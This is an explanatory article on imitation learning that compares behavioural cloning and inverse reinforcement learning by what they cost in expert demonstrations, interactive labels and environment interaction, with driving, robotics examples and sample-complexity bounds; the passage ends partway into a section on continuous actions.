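# Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning: what they cost in expert actions and environment interaction

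## Background: learning from an expert and the costs to be counted

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from the behaviour of an expert, usually a person but sometimes another program. The field grew out of two methods. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the program to copy what the expert did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from the behaviour what the expert was trying to achieve, usually to train a program to achieve the same thing. BC tends to need many recorded actions, while IRL can work with few demonstrations but then requires the program to practise, often for a very long time.

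### A car on a road

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane for one minute while a computer chooses a steering angle ten times a second. The state, s, describes the car's situation at one of those moments, such as its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and its speed. The action, a, is the steering angle. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in one run, here 600. A trajectory is the full record of a run (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on to step H). The next state, s′, depends on the present state, the action and chance, such as a gust of wind. The dynamics are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of each next state.

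A reward, r, is a number attached to each step. Suppose the car earns 1 for every step in its lane and 0 otherwise. The sum over a run is the return, and the expected return is its average over many runs of the same policy:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

A driver who never leaves the lane has an expected return of 600. These parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard model for problems of this kind. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses it to state the aim of imitation. If π_E is the expert's policy, the learner should choose a policy π that makes the difference J(π_E) − J(π) small, although the learner never observes the reward that defines J. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference the imitation gap. The expert need not be optimal, since the gap only compares the learner with the expert.

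A "demonstration" usually means a recording of one whole run, but *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a single state-action pair. By that definition, one recorded run of the car counts as 600 demonstrations.

### Why people demonstrate instead of writing a reward

An engineer who had a reward function could let the car learn by trial and error, without an expert, but the reward function is hard to write. One point per step in the lane leaves out nearly everything that matters in traffic. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a highway driver trades off, including following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these.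 Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could supply the weights, and it is much easier to show somebody how to drive than to specify them.

Later work on learned driving supports this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine reward functions from research papers and compared a trip in which the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher return, though one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world caution isn't expected. The mistake is easy to make. With one point per metre of progress and a penalty of 100 for a collision, a crash halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns 400 points and staying parked earns none. Knox and colleagues also asked how researchers had arrived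 at their rewards, and all eight teams that described the process had adjusted them by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Each adjustment requires more training, so writing a reward by hand takes practice runs as well as thought.

Demonstrations do not perfectly reflect what people want. The Stanford course notes *Imitation Learning* cite an experiment in which people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and later judged their own driving too aggressive.

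### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Supervised learning fits a function to example pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A loss function measures how far the function's outputs are from the correct ones, and training adjusts the function's parameters to make the loss small. For the car, the inputs are states from a human's drive and the outputs are the human's steering angles. The usual theory assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. This is often reasonable in image classification, because mistaking a cat for a dog does not change the next photograph. But steering does change the next state, as Cevher (2025) stresses in *Imitation Learning*, a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL. A small error can therefore take the car to places the human never visited, where it makes further errors, a problem called compounding error.

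In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to a higher return. Because it has no correct actions to copy, it has to explore, which means trying some actions that turn out badly. If rewards are rare, it may fail many times before it has anything to learn from. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) state in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that RL often requires billions of steps. Classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) multiplies the number of steps because it solves a new RL problem (the inner loop) for every reward function it considers.

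### Four kinds of cost

An action label is the expert's action in a given state, recorded in a form the learner can execute. For example, a log of steering angles contains action labels, unlike a film of the same drive taken from the pavement. Labels usually take the least effort to collect when the expert records them in advance, working alone and at normal speed. One minute of driving yields 600 labels this way. However, Gavenski and colleagues describe datasets with recorded actions as uncommon in the real world and costly to create.

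An interactive label is one that the expert supplies on request, for a state the learner has reached. The expert therefore has to be available during training, an assumption the Stanford notes mention only in the margin. On robots, the expert often supplies these labels through a takeover. *TILDE* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a person watches the robot work, takes control when it goes wrong and steers it back, and the corrective actions are added to the training data. The experiments in *Easy-IIL* (2026) used ten demonstrations collected in advance, then four rounds of five interactive runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts each interactive label as C ordinary ones, where C is at least 1 and depends on the application. It adds that a short takeover may take less effort than separate questions about each state in it.

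An environment step is one action that the learner executes during training, in the real world or in a simulator. Steps the expert takes while recording demonstrations do not count.

The last cost is special access, meaning any use of the environment beyond starting each run at the beginning and acting from there. Known dynamics let a planner calculate what an action would lead to without trying it. A simulator can produce outcomes on demand, though its dynamics may not be available as equations. A reset puts the learner into a chosen state in the middle of a task, such as halfway round a bend. Such access can greatly reduce the practice a learner needs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved that the number of environment steps in traditional IRL grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, but only polynomially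 in each round of training if the learner is reset to states from the expert's demonstrations.

### What the costs amount to in different settings

In text generation almost all of this is cheap. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at a choice among 32,000 to 128,000 options. The dynamics consist of appending the token. They are known and involve no chance. A reset means feeding in a partial sentence, and Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, accordingly treat it as free. Recorded labels are plentiful too, since every existing text is already a record of which token its writer chose next. Interactive labels from people would still be slow, but a second model can stand in for the person. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026),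 a student model writes up to 512 tokens and a fixed teacher model scores the choices along the way. (A model that sends emails or makes purchases has left this comfortable setting, because it cannot take those actions back.)

A video game's dynamics would be tedious to write out as a formula, but a computer can run them, often much faster than real time. Crashes are harmless, a saved game serves as a reset, and human play is easy to log because the actions are button presses. Driving simulators share most of these properties. Gigapixel, a simulator by Rowe and colleagues, produces 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, counting each simulated car separately. At that rate a billion steps take about five and a half hours, while a real car making ten decisions a second would need more than three years of nonstop driving.

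Simulated steps still take computation. Photorealistic simulators run far more slowly than Gigapixel, which draws cars as plain boxes, and a large neural network adds its own computation at every step. Rowe and colleagues found RL too computationally demanding for their full-size driving model even in their own simulator, so they used RL to train a small teacher on simplified inputs and had it label the states that the large model reached. These interactive labels took no human time, but the teacher first needed its own practice in simulation.

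For a physical robot or car, every step takes real time and some steps break things. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that RL needs far more driving than anyone can safely collect on real roads. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the self-play system GigaFlow covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, which would take one car at 100 km/h about 1,800 years. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers resets impractical where it is hard to put a robot into a particular state. For example, nobody can put a real car back into a skid at 90 km/h, though a person can easily put a robot arm's cup back on the table. These difficulties partly explain why, as Rowe and colleagues report, BC on logs of human driving remains the dominant way to train driving models that work directly from sensor data. The logs already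 contain the labels, and training on them doesn't require putting a half-trained car on the road.

### What each method requires

Cevher's lecture and the 2021 framework of Swamy and colleagues both sort imitation methods by what they require from the expert and the environment, and both classify the main methods the same way.

| Method | Labels recorded in advance | Interactive labels | Environment steps | Special access |
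|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No | None |
| Interactive imitation | Optional | Yes | Yes | None |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Usually | No | Yes, often very many | Often known dynamics or a simulator |

The entry for IRL is "usually" because Abbeel and Ng's rewards depend only on states, so their method needs to know where the expert's car went but not the steering angles. The "no" for BC under environment steps applies only to training. Testing the learned policy still requires letting it drive the car.

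### Counting runs or counting labels

A comparison between BC and interactive imitation also depends on the unit used to count expert data. Foster and colleagues count trajectories. In their interactive setting, the expert labels all H states of each run the learner makes, so an interactive run and an ordinary demonstration each count as one trajectory. Using this count, they proved that without further assumptions about the policies, interactive methods cannot improve in general on BC with a suitable loss function.

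Li and Zhang count labelled states, which can reverse the ranking. Their algorithm asks for one label per run and updates the policy immediately, so the next label is for a state that the improved policy reaches. The advantage depends on recoverability, μ, which is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The interactive method has the better guarantee as long as C, the cost of an interactive label relative to a recorded one, is well below R/μ, where R is the highest possible return. For the car, R is 600. On a wide, empty road, a bad turn of the wheel might lose 6 points before the expert straightens the car. R/μ is then 100, so an interactive label could cost many times as much as a recorded one and still be worth using. On a cliff road, the same mistake could lose nearly all 600 points, which would reduce R/μ to about 1 and remove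 the advantage.

These guarantees do not include environment steps. Collecting 600 labels at one per run may require up to 600 one-minute runs, or ten hours of driving. An expert who labels every state of a single run supplies as many labels from one minute of driving.

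## Behavioural cloning and the recording of expert actions

### The algorithm

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes behavioural cloning in three steps: collect a dataset of demonstrations, define a loss function, and adjust the policy's parameters until the loss on that dataset is small. The dataset consists of pairs (s, a). The parameters, θ, are the adjustable numbers inside the policy, such as the connection strengths in a neural network.

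The loss depends on the kind of action. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the most common choice, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), is squared error:

L(θ) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − π_θ(sᵢ))²

If the driver steered 5 degrees and the policy outputs 3, that pair adds 4 to the loss. For a choice among separate options, such as braking, coasting or accelerating, the policy outputs a probability for each option and the usual choice is log loss:

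L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 / π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ))

A policy that gave the driver's choice a probability of 80% adds about 0.2 to the log loss for that pair, while one that gave it 1% adds 4.6. Minimising squared error is the same as minimising log loss for a policy whose probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its output.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits poorly when an expert has two good options. Suppose a branch lies in the road, and drivers pass it by steering 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half. A policy that always steers left has an average squared error of 200. Driving straight at the branch has an average squared error of 100, so training favours it. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) states the general result: minimising squared error moves the policy towards the mean of the valid actions, which is typically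 not a valid action itself.

One remedy is to divide the continuous range of actions into bins and train with log loss, so that the policy can put half its probability on the left and half on the right. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) did this for a robot control model at Google, dividing each component of the robot's action into 256 bins. Other policies use diffusion or flow models, which learn to turn random noise into samples from the expert's range of actions.

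Training repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, using only the data already in the dataset. Neither the reward r nor the dynamics P appears in either formula, so training doesn't require running the policy to see where its actions lead, and the car doesn't have to be driven. The result is the policy π_θ.

The loss, though, only measures how closely the policy matches the expert in states the expert visited. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low loss on held-out recordings does not guarantee that the policy will complete the task, and recommends running it through whole tasks. This can take a lot of robot time. Brohan and colleagues ran more than 3,000 real-world trials to evaluate RT-1 and its competitors, and built a simulator to help choose between versions of the model.

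### ALVINN

Gavenski and colleagues credit Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University with the original work on behavioural cloning. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. The network's inputs were a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one unit indicating whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. Forty-five of its output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the most active one.

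Pomerleau trained the 1989 version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, without a human driver to copy. The program that drew the images also supplied the correct steering for each, which was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Real images seemed impractical because the network would need examples from many roads and conditions, and a change in the camera's angle would mean collecting them all again. After training, the network came within two units of the correct answer on about 90% of new artificial images. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through campus woodland at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

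Drawing the artificial road images took about six hours of computing, and a network trained only on gentle artificial curves performed poorly on sharp real ones. By 1991 the system learned from a person instead. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van along a test road at about 4 mph while the network trained on the live camera image and the driver's current steering direction.

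A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of returning to it. Pomerleau had foreseen this problem in 1989. The 1991 system shifted every camera image in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, to show the road as it would look from up to 1.75 metres off course. It then calculated an adjusted steering direction for each shifted image. Each human action thus produced 15 training pairs, one recorded and 14 computed.

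A second problem was that a long straight road could fill the training data with near-identical images and make the network forget how to take bends. The system kept a buffer of 200 examples. Each time 15 new ones arrived, they replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The random replacements stopped the driver's occasional steering mistakes from accumulating, since the network would never fit those well enough for them to be among the ten.

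Training took about 50 rounds, or five minutes. It used only 50 camera images, each labelled with a human steering direction, and shifting the images expanded these to 750 training pairs. The trained network could drive on parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, and they drove for up to half a mile before reaching the end of the road or a difficult junction.

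ALVINN needed so few human actions partly because its task was narrow. The network only steered, and simple geometry gave both the view from a displaced van and the correction it required. Few tasks allow this. Shifting an image sideways, for example, does not show what a robot should do after a cup has slipped in its fingers.

### The flight-simulator clones

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, cloned the behaviour of people using several controls to fly a simulated aircraft. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, report that three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, flying out, making two turns, lining up with the runway, descending and landing. A flight could produce up to 1,000 control actions, and the whole dataset held about 90,000.

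The pilots used a mouse and keyboard, so logging was simple. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator wrote the new setting and the aircraft's state to a file. Deciding which state belonged with which action was harder, because people take at least a second to respond to a sudden event, and pilots also act on where they expect the aircraft to be. Sammut and colleagues paired each action with an earlier state, but they had to guess the delay because the log didn't record what the pilot was reacting to. They also had to filter out the intermediate positions logged whenever a pilot pushed the stick out and let it return.

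Each pilot's clone was a set of 28 decision trees, one for each of four controls in each of seven stages. A decision tree is a sequence of tests on the state that ends in an action. One take-off rule pulled the stick back firmly once the aircraft was moving and levelled it when the nose had risen past a set angle. The researchers kept the pilots' data separate because the pilots flew differently. One might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators (the surfaces that tilt the nose up or down), so mixing their data would have caused the same problem as the branch in the road.

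The resulting autopilots flew the route from take-off to landing, with some hand-written code to decide when one stage ended and the next began. They flew more smoothly than the pilots they learned from, because simplifying the trees removed branches based on little data, along with many of the pilots' stray movements. However, Bain and Sammut report that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data, which they attribute to rules that link situations to actions without representing the goal.

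### What an action label requires

In ALVINN and the flight clones, the human and the program used the same controls, so a sensor on the steering system or a line of code in the simulator could record exactly what the learner would later have to output. A robot arm has no steering wheel for a person to operate, but its action labels must still be commands in its own action space, the set of quantities the learner controls. RT-1's commands consisted of seven numbers for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that switched between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) note in *DROID* that recordings with both observations and actions cannot easily be scraped from the internet, where text and pictures are plentiful.

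The internet has a great deal of video of people using their hands, but it comes without joint commands. Software can estimate a hand's pose from video, but Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, explain that these estimates are imprecise and that no exact conversion exists, because human and robot hands differ in shape and in how their joints move. Robot hands also differ from one another. The two models in their experiments have 6 and 20 independently controlled movements per hand, so a single human grasp would need two quite different sets of labels. Even a perfect conversion would give only the shape of the grasp, not how hard to squeeze.

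Lee and colleagues tested two earlier methods that convert hand movements into robot actions. They used seven tasks for which they had human videos but no robot demonstrations. On one robot, the average success rate was 3.1% without the videos, 5.1% with one method and 8.2% with the other. Inaccurate action labels may not fully explain why success stayed low, since a human arm also looks different from the robot arm in the policy's input when it runs.

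The number of demonstrations needed also depends on who gives them. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares better and worse demonstrations by how much each improves the learned policy. With a time limit of 25 seconds, it took about 62 worse demonstrations, and three times as much recording time, to match 40 better ones. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped about as much as adding another 18 better ones.

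### Teleoperation

The standard way to get labels for a robot is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot through the task. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how the operator moves controls connected to the robot while a computer records the robot's state and images from cameras, often mounted on the robot. The model then learns to predict the robot's next actions, for example as joint angles. Because the robot performs the task itself, the data closely match what it can do, and nobody has to convert human movements into robot movements.

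Potter thinks expense is probably the biggest drawback. Every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator, so doubling the data roughly doubles the cost. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports a human time of about 48 seconds per demonstration, including putting the objects back, or about two hours for 150 demonstrations of a placement task.

Much of the time spent recording demonstrations by teleoperation goes into working through the controls. *RoboPaint* (2026) compared trained operators teleoperating a robot with operators doing the same tasks by hand. Teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for simple picking and placing, and up to 5.33 times for more complicated jobs such as clearing a table or folding clothes. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) likewise found recording by hand about five times faster. The hand recordings contain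 no robot commands, so the extra time is, in effect, spent obtaining the action labels.

Potter also complains that teleoperation is clumsy. Operators often cannot feel the object they are handling, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate well. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FOMI*, built a scissor-shaped device whose links carry the force from the object to the hand when a person grips with it directly. That mechanical connection is gone when the device controls a distant robot, so the operator has to work by sight. Other teleoperation systems restore the sensation with force sensors and motors, but this adds equipment to each station.

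Potter also understands that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training, though he gives no figure. Public figures for DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, are more encouraging, with roughly 16,000 of some 92,000 runs (about 17%) marked unsuccessful by its collectors. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reused the dataset, filtered out idle stretches and still kept 74,604 successful episodes, nearly all of them. However, these were research projects with a careful protocol, and a successful run can still be slow or awkward. A developer who wants only fluent demonstrations would discard more.

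### The labour behind large robot datasets

Google's researchers collected roughly 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1 with 13 robots over 17 months, or just under 600 per robot per month. They worked mostly at copies of office kitchen counters. Each robot drove itself to its station and gave the operator an instruction to demonstrate, such as picking up a can of iced tea, along with directions for rearranging the scene. The operator stood within sight of the robot and held two virtual-reality remotes. Moving a remote moved the gripper, and a joystick drove the base.

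With this data, BC produced a policy that carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones. Success fell to 59% when Brohan and colleagues changed the background, for example by moving the robot to a new kitchen or adding a patterned tablecloth, so the many demonstrations from a few rooms had not fully prepared it for other rooms.

DROID's collectors concentrated on variety instead. Fifty people recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes across 52 buildings, using 18 identical robot arms on wheeled desks in North America, Asia and Europe. For each scene, a collector moved the robot in, positioned and calibrated the cameras, typed in the tasks that were possible there, and typically recorded about 20 minutes of data before moving on. Crowd workers later wrote descriptions of each recording. A year's work produced 350 hours of data, or seven hours per collector.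 Presumably few of them worked on it full-time, but setting up clearly took a substantial share of the effort. The variety helped. In tests on six tasks, adding DROID to the training data improved policies by 20% on average over the best existing approaches that used large robot datasets.

Newer collections record whole-body actions in private homes. BitRobot, Unitree and Hugging Face's *HIW500* (2026) contains more than 500 hours of a teleoperated Unitree G1 humanoid robot doing housework in real homes in Southeast Asia, including sweeping floors, restocking fridges and hanging keys on hooks. Its action records cover 29 joints, and more than 148,000 annotations mark the steps within each task. Recording equipment need not be expensive, since the two-armed station in *MolmoAct2* cost less than $6,000. Handheld grippers and wearable cameras can record actions without a robot, but teleoperation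 still needs a person at the controls for every hour recorded.

These datasets are still small compared with text datasets. DROID logged actions 15 times a second, so its 350 hours contain about 19 million labelled steps. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens according to Potter, or roughly 16,000 tokens for every step in DROID. The difference in useful information is probably even larger, because two robot commands a fifteenth of a second apart are often almost the same.

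## How many demonstrations behavioural cloning needs

The number of demonstrations BC needs depends largely on compounding error, and in particular on how much of a run one mistake can spoil.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing-game policy that failed three or four times per lap. The policy was a linear rule that turned a screen image into a steering angle, fitted to recordings of a person's driving. It failed because small steering errors took the car towards the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven. More recorded driving did not stop the failures. The rule was not overfitted, since its error on held-out images was close to its error on the training images, and a linear rule was good enough for the track.

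### The H²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much compounding error can cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the H steps of the expert's runs. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. If a mistake had no effect on later states, the learner would lose at most Hε points per run. With compounding, the limit grows with the square of the horizon:

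J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ H²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves a slightly more general version by considering runs that the expert starts and the learner finishes. Let M_k be the policy in which the expert acts for the first k steps and the learner acts for the rest, so M_H is the expert and M_0 is the learner.

1. The whole gap is the sum of H smaller gaps, J(M_k) − J(M_{k−1}), for k from 1 to H.
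2. M_k and M_{k−1} both follow the expert until step k − 1. They therefore reach step k in the same states with the same probabilities, and these are the expert's states.
3. At step k, M_k takes the expert's action and M_{k−1} takes the learner's. These differ with probability ε_k, the learner's error rate at that step.
4. Afterwards, both follow the learner. If they took the same action at step k, they earn the same on average from then on. If they took different actions, the difference can cost at most all the remaining points, and there are never more than H of those.
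5. Each small gap is therefore at most Hε_k. Since ε is the average of the ε_k, they add up to Hε, and the total is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

H is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the H steps and can ruin all the steps that follow. Suppose the car from the first section matches its driver 99.9% of the time, but leaves the lane for good after its first mistake. Over 600 steps, it loses about 149 points on average, compared with 0.6 if each mistake took away only one point. Doubling the drive to 1,200 steps raises the loss to about 502 points, more than three times as much.

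In most tasks, mistakes do less damage than this. Bagnell suggests treating H as the time over which a mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the run. If the car's policy always recovered within 20 steps, the car could lose at most 20 points per mistake in step 4 of the proof, and the limit for the 600-step drive would fall from 360 points to 12. The lower limit requires the learner to recover by itself, whereas recoverability (μ) measures the damage when the expert takes over.

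### Kääriäinen's sequence example

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the number of mistakes can be calculated exactly. A learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training it always receives the correct previous item, and its error rate is ε. In use, it receives its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes over H items can then reach

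H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 29 mistakes, compared with one if errors did not compound.

A sequence that alternates between two symbols, ABABAB, gives exactly this formula. The learner has learned to write the opposite of the previous symbol, but slips 1% of the time. After one slip it keeps alternating, so every symbol is wrong until a second slip corrects the pattern. The chance of a wrong symbol is 1% at the first position, 9% at the tenth and 43% at the hundredth. A sequence of ten symbols has about 0.5 expected mistakes, and a sequence ten times longer has about 55 times as many. The growth eventually slows because the chance of a wrong symbol never exceeds 50%.

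### From an error rate to a number of demonstrations

The H²ε bound assumes a given error rate, ε. Rajaraman and colleagues studied how many demonstrations BC needs to reach a given error rate in a task with a finite number of states, |S|. Their expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. BC copies the expert in every state that appears in the data and guesses in the others.

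If a state comes up with probability p at a given step, it is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N. The states likely to be missing are therefore rare ones, which the learner seldom needs. Summing over all states, Rajaraman and colleagues found that the expected error rate is at most 4|S|/(9N). Substituting this for ε in H²ε gives an expected gap of the order of |S|H²/N. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many demonstrations. If the horizon doubles, keeping the gap at the same number of points takes four times as many demonstrations, while keeping it at the same fraction of the return takes twice as many.

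They also proved that no algorithm can improve on |S|H²/N in the worst case, except by a constant factor. In their worst case, the expert's action always leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the run. Nearly all the states have a probability of only 1/(N + 1) each, so at any given step, each of these has about a 37% chance of appearing in none of the N demonstrations. When the learner reaches a state missing from the demonstrations, it has to guess, and a wrong guess means it gets no reward for the rest of the run.

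Querying the expert during the run does not help in this task. A learner that departs from the expert's action reaches the dead end, where further labels are useless. It learns most by following the expert all the way, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

Knowing the dynamics does help. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert in every state found in the first half. For the remaining states, it uses the dynamics to calculate where each candidate policy would go after reaching a state not found in the first half. It then chooses the policy whose distribution of states and actions best matches the second half.

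This reduces the gap to the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N, so the same guarantee needs fewer demonstrations by a factor of √H, or about 24 for the 600-step drive, ignoring constants. But the learner needs special access to the environment and has to solve a difficult optimisation problem. If the dynamics and the solution are only approximate, the guarantee still holds in a somewhat weaker form. Even perfect knowledge of the dynamics cannot reduce the worst-case gap below the order of |S|H/N, because a run may start in a state that no demonstration covered and stay there to the end, and the learner cannot infer from the dynamics what the expert would have done.

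### Linear growth with log loss

These results allow the policy to be completely different at every step. Foster and colleagues found that the square disappears for policies closer to the ones people actually train. In their analysis, BC chooses from a set of candidate policies, Π, called the policy class. They make four assumptions: training minimises log loss, the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the policy class contains the expert's own policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

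J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the highest possible return. If every step can earn one point, R equals H, so the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows linearly with H.

With 1,000 demonstrations of the 600-step drive, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the formula limits the loss to 84 points. For a 1,200-step drive, the limit is 168 points. Both limits are 14% of the expert's return, so the same number of demonstrations guarantees the same fraction of the expert's performance at either length.

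The proof avoids the extra factor of H by counting runs instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert would disagree at least once during a run. A run without a disagreement loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ. ρ is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because both produce the same run until they first disagree.

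The log losses from one run add up to the log loss for the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising them therefore fits the policy to complete runs, and Foster and colleagues show that this reduces ρ to the order of log|Π|/N. The earlier analysis applied the same limit to the error rate per step, then multiplied by H because the policy can err at any of the H steps in a run.

Foster and colleagues prove that interactive labels cannot improve on this result in general. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and a wrong action loses at most one point if the expert then takes over. Even so, for every method, interactive or not, some choice of reward and expert makes the expected gap at least of order H/N.

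Interaction can still help in particular tasks. In one example from Foster and colleagues, a learner can find out which policy the expert is following in a few runs by exploring a state that the expert never visits. In another, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but the second is easy. With interactive labels, the learner can get the first action wrong and learn how to correct it. Foster and colleagues describe both examples as somewhat contrived.

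### What happens without the assumptions

Human experts are rarely deterministic. A driver may pass a fallen branch on the left one day and on the right the next, so the learner has to estimate how often the driver chooses each side, which takes more data than copying a fixed choice. In the worst case, halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and the number needed for a fixed gap in points grows with H² again. Interactive labels do not avoid this. However, growth is still linear in H if no single action can change the expected return by much in either direction.

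Sharing parameters across steps lets the learner apply an example from one step to all the others. A neural network that steers a car uses the same weights at step 1 and step 600. If it had separate weights for each step, it would have to learn 600 policies, and log|Π| would grow with H. The number of demonstrations needed would then grow with H² again, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound. Interactive labels can reduce that number when parameters aren't shared, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. But Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps.

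Counting wrong actions instead of using log loss gives a similar guarantee if every candidate policy is deterministic and training reaches zero errors. Training usually stops short of that, and if it leaves an error rate of ε per step, the policy can lose as much as RHε in reward, which is H²ε when every step earns a point. Stopping slightly above the minimum does less harm with log loss, because the excess log loss per run is multiplied by R but not by H.

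The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the policy class contains the expert, which Bagnell calls generally far too strict. A learner too small to represent the expert will make some errors however much data it has. If even its best policy disagrees with the driver on 0.1% of steps, the guarantee for the 600-step drive allows a loss of 360 points, regardless of the number of demonstrations. This may have happened in the racing game, where a linear rule could keep the car on the track but may not have been able to reproduce the person's steering on every image.

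A small learner is not always this badly affected. Foster and colleagues obtain a guarantee without the extra H if some candidate policy assigns nearly the same probabilities as the expert to whole runs. That condition is much stronger than matching most individual actions.

### Tests on Walker2d and BeamRider

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with experts that were themselves neural networks. They made each expert deterministic and gave the learner a network of the same design with new random weights, so the learner could represent the expert. The tasks included Walker2d, which involves controlling six joints to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed at 1.

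For a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in Walker2d was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because a longer demonstration contains more labelled steps. Since the returns were scaled, a constant shortfall means that the shortfall in unscaled points grows linearly with the horizon, as the theory predicts.

By contrast, when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, its shortfall grew with the length of the sequence, even though it shared parameters across steps. The researchers say this is because longer sequences require a more complex policy and therefore a larger policy class. A longer horizon can thus increase the number of demonstrations needed by making the expert's behaviour harder to represent. These tests were designed to satisfy most of the theory's assumptions, so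 they do not show how BC would scale with human demonstrators, who vary and whose behaviour may be too complex for the network to represent.

### Continuous actions

A learner can match the expert exactly when actions are discrete, such as button presses or text tokens, but almost never when they are continuous, such as steering angles. By the definition used so far, a policy that steers 3.01 degrees where the expert steered 3 has made a mistake. Its error rate is therefore close to 100%, and H²ε is no longer a useful bound. Performance depends instead on how quickly small deviations grow.

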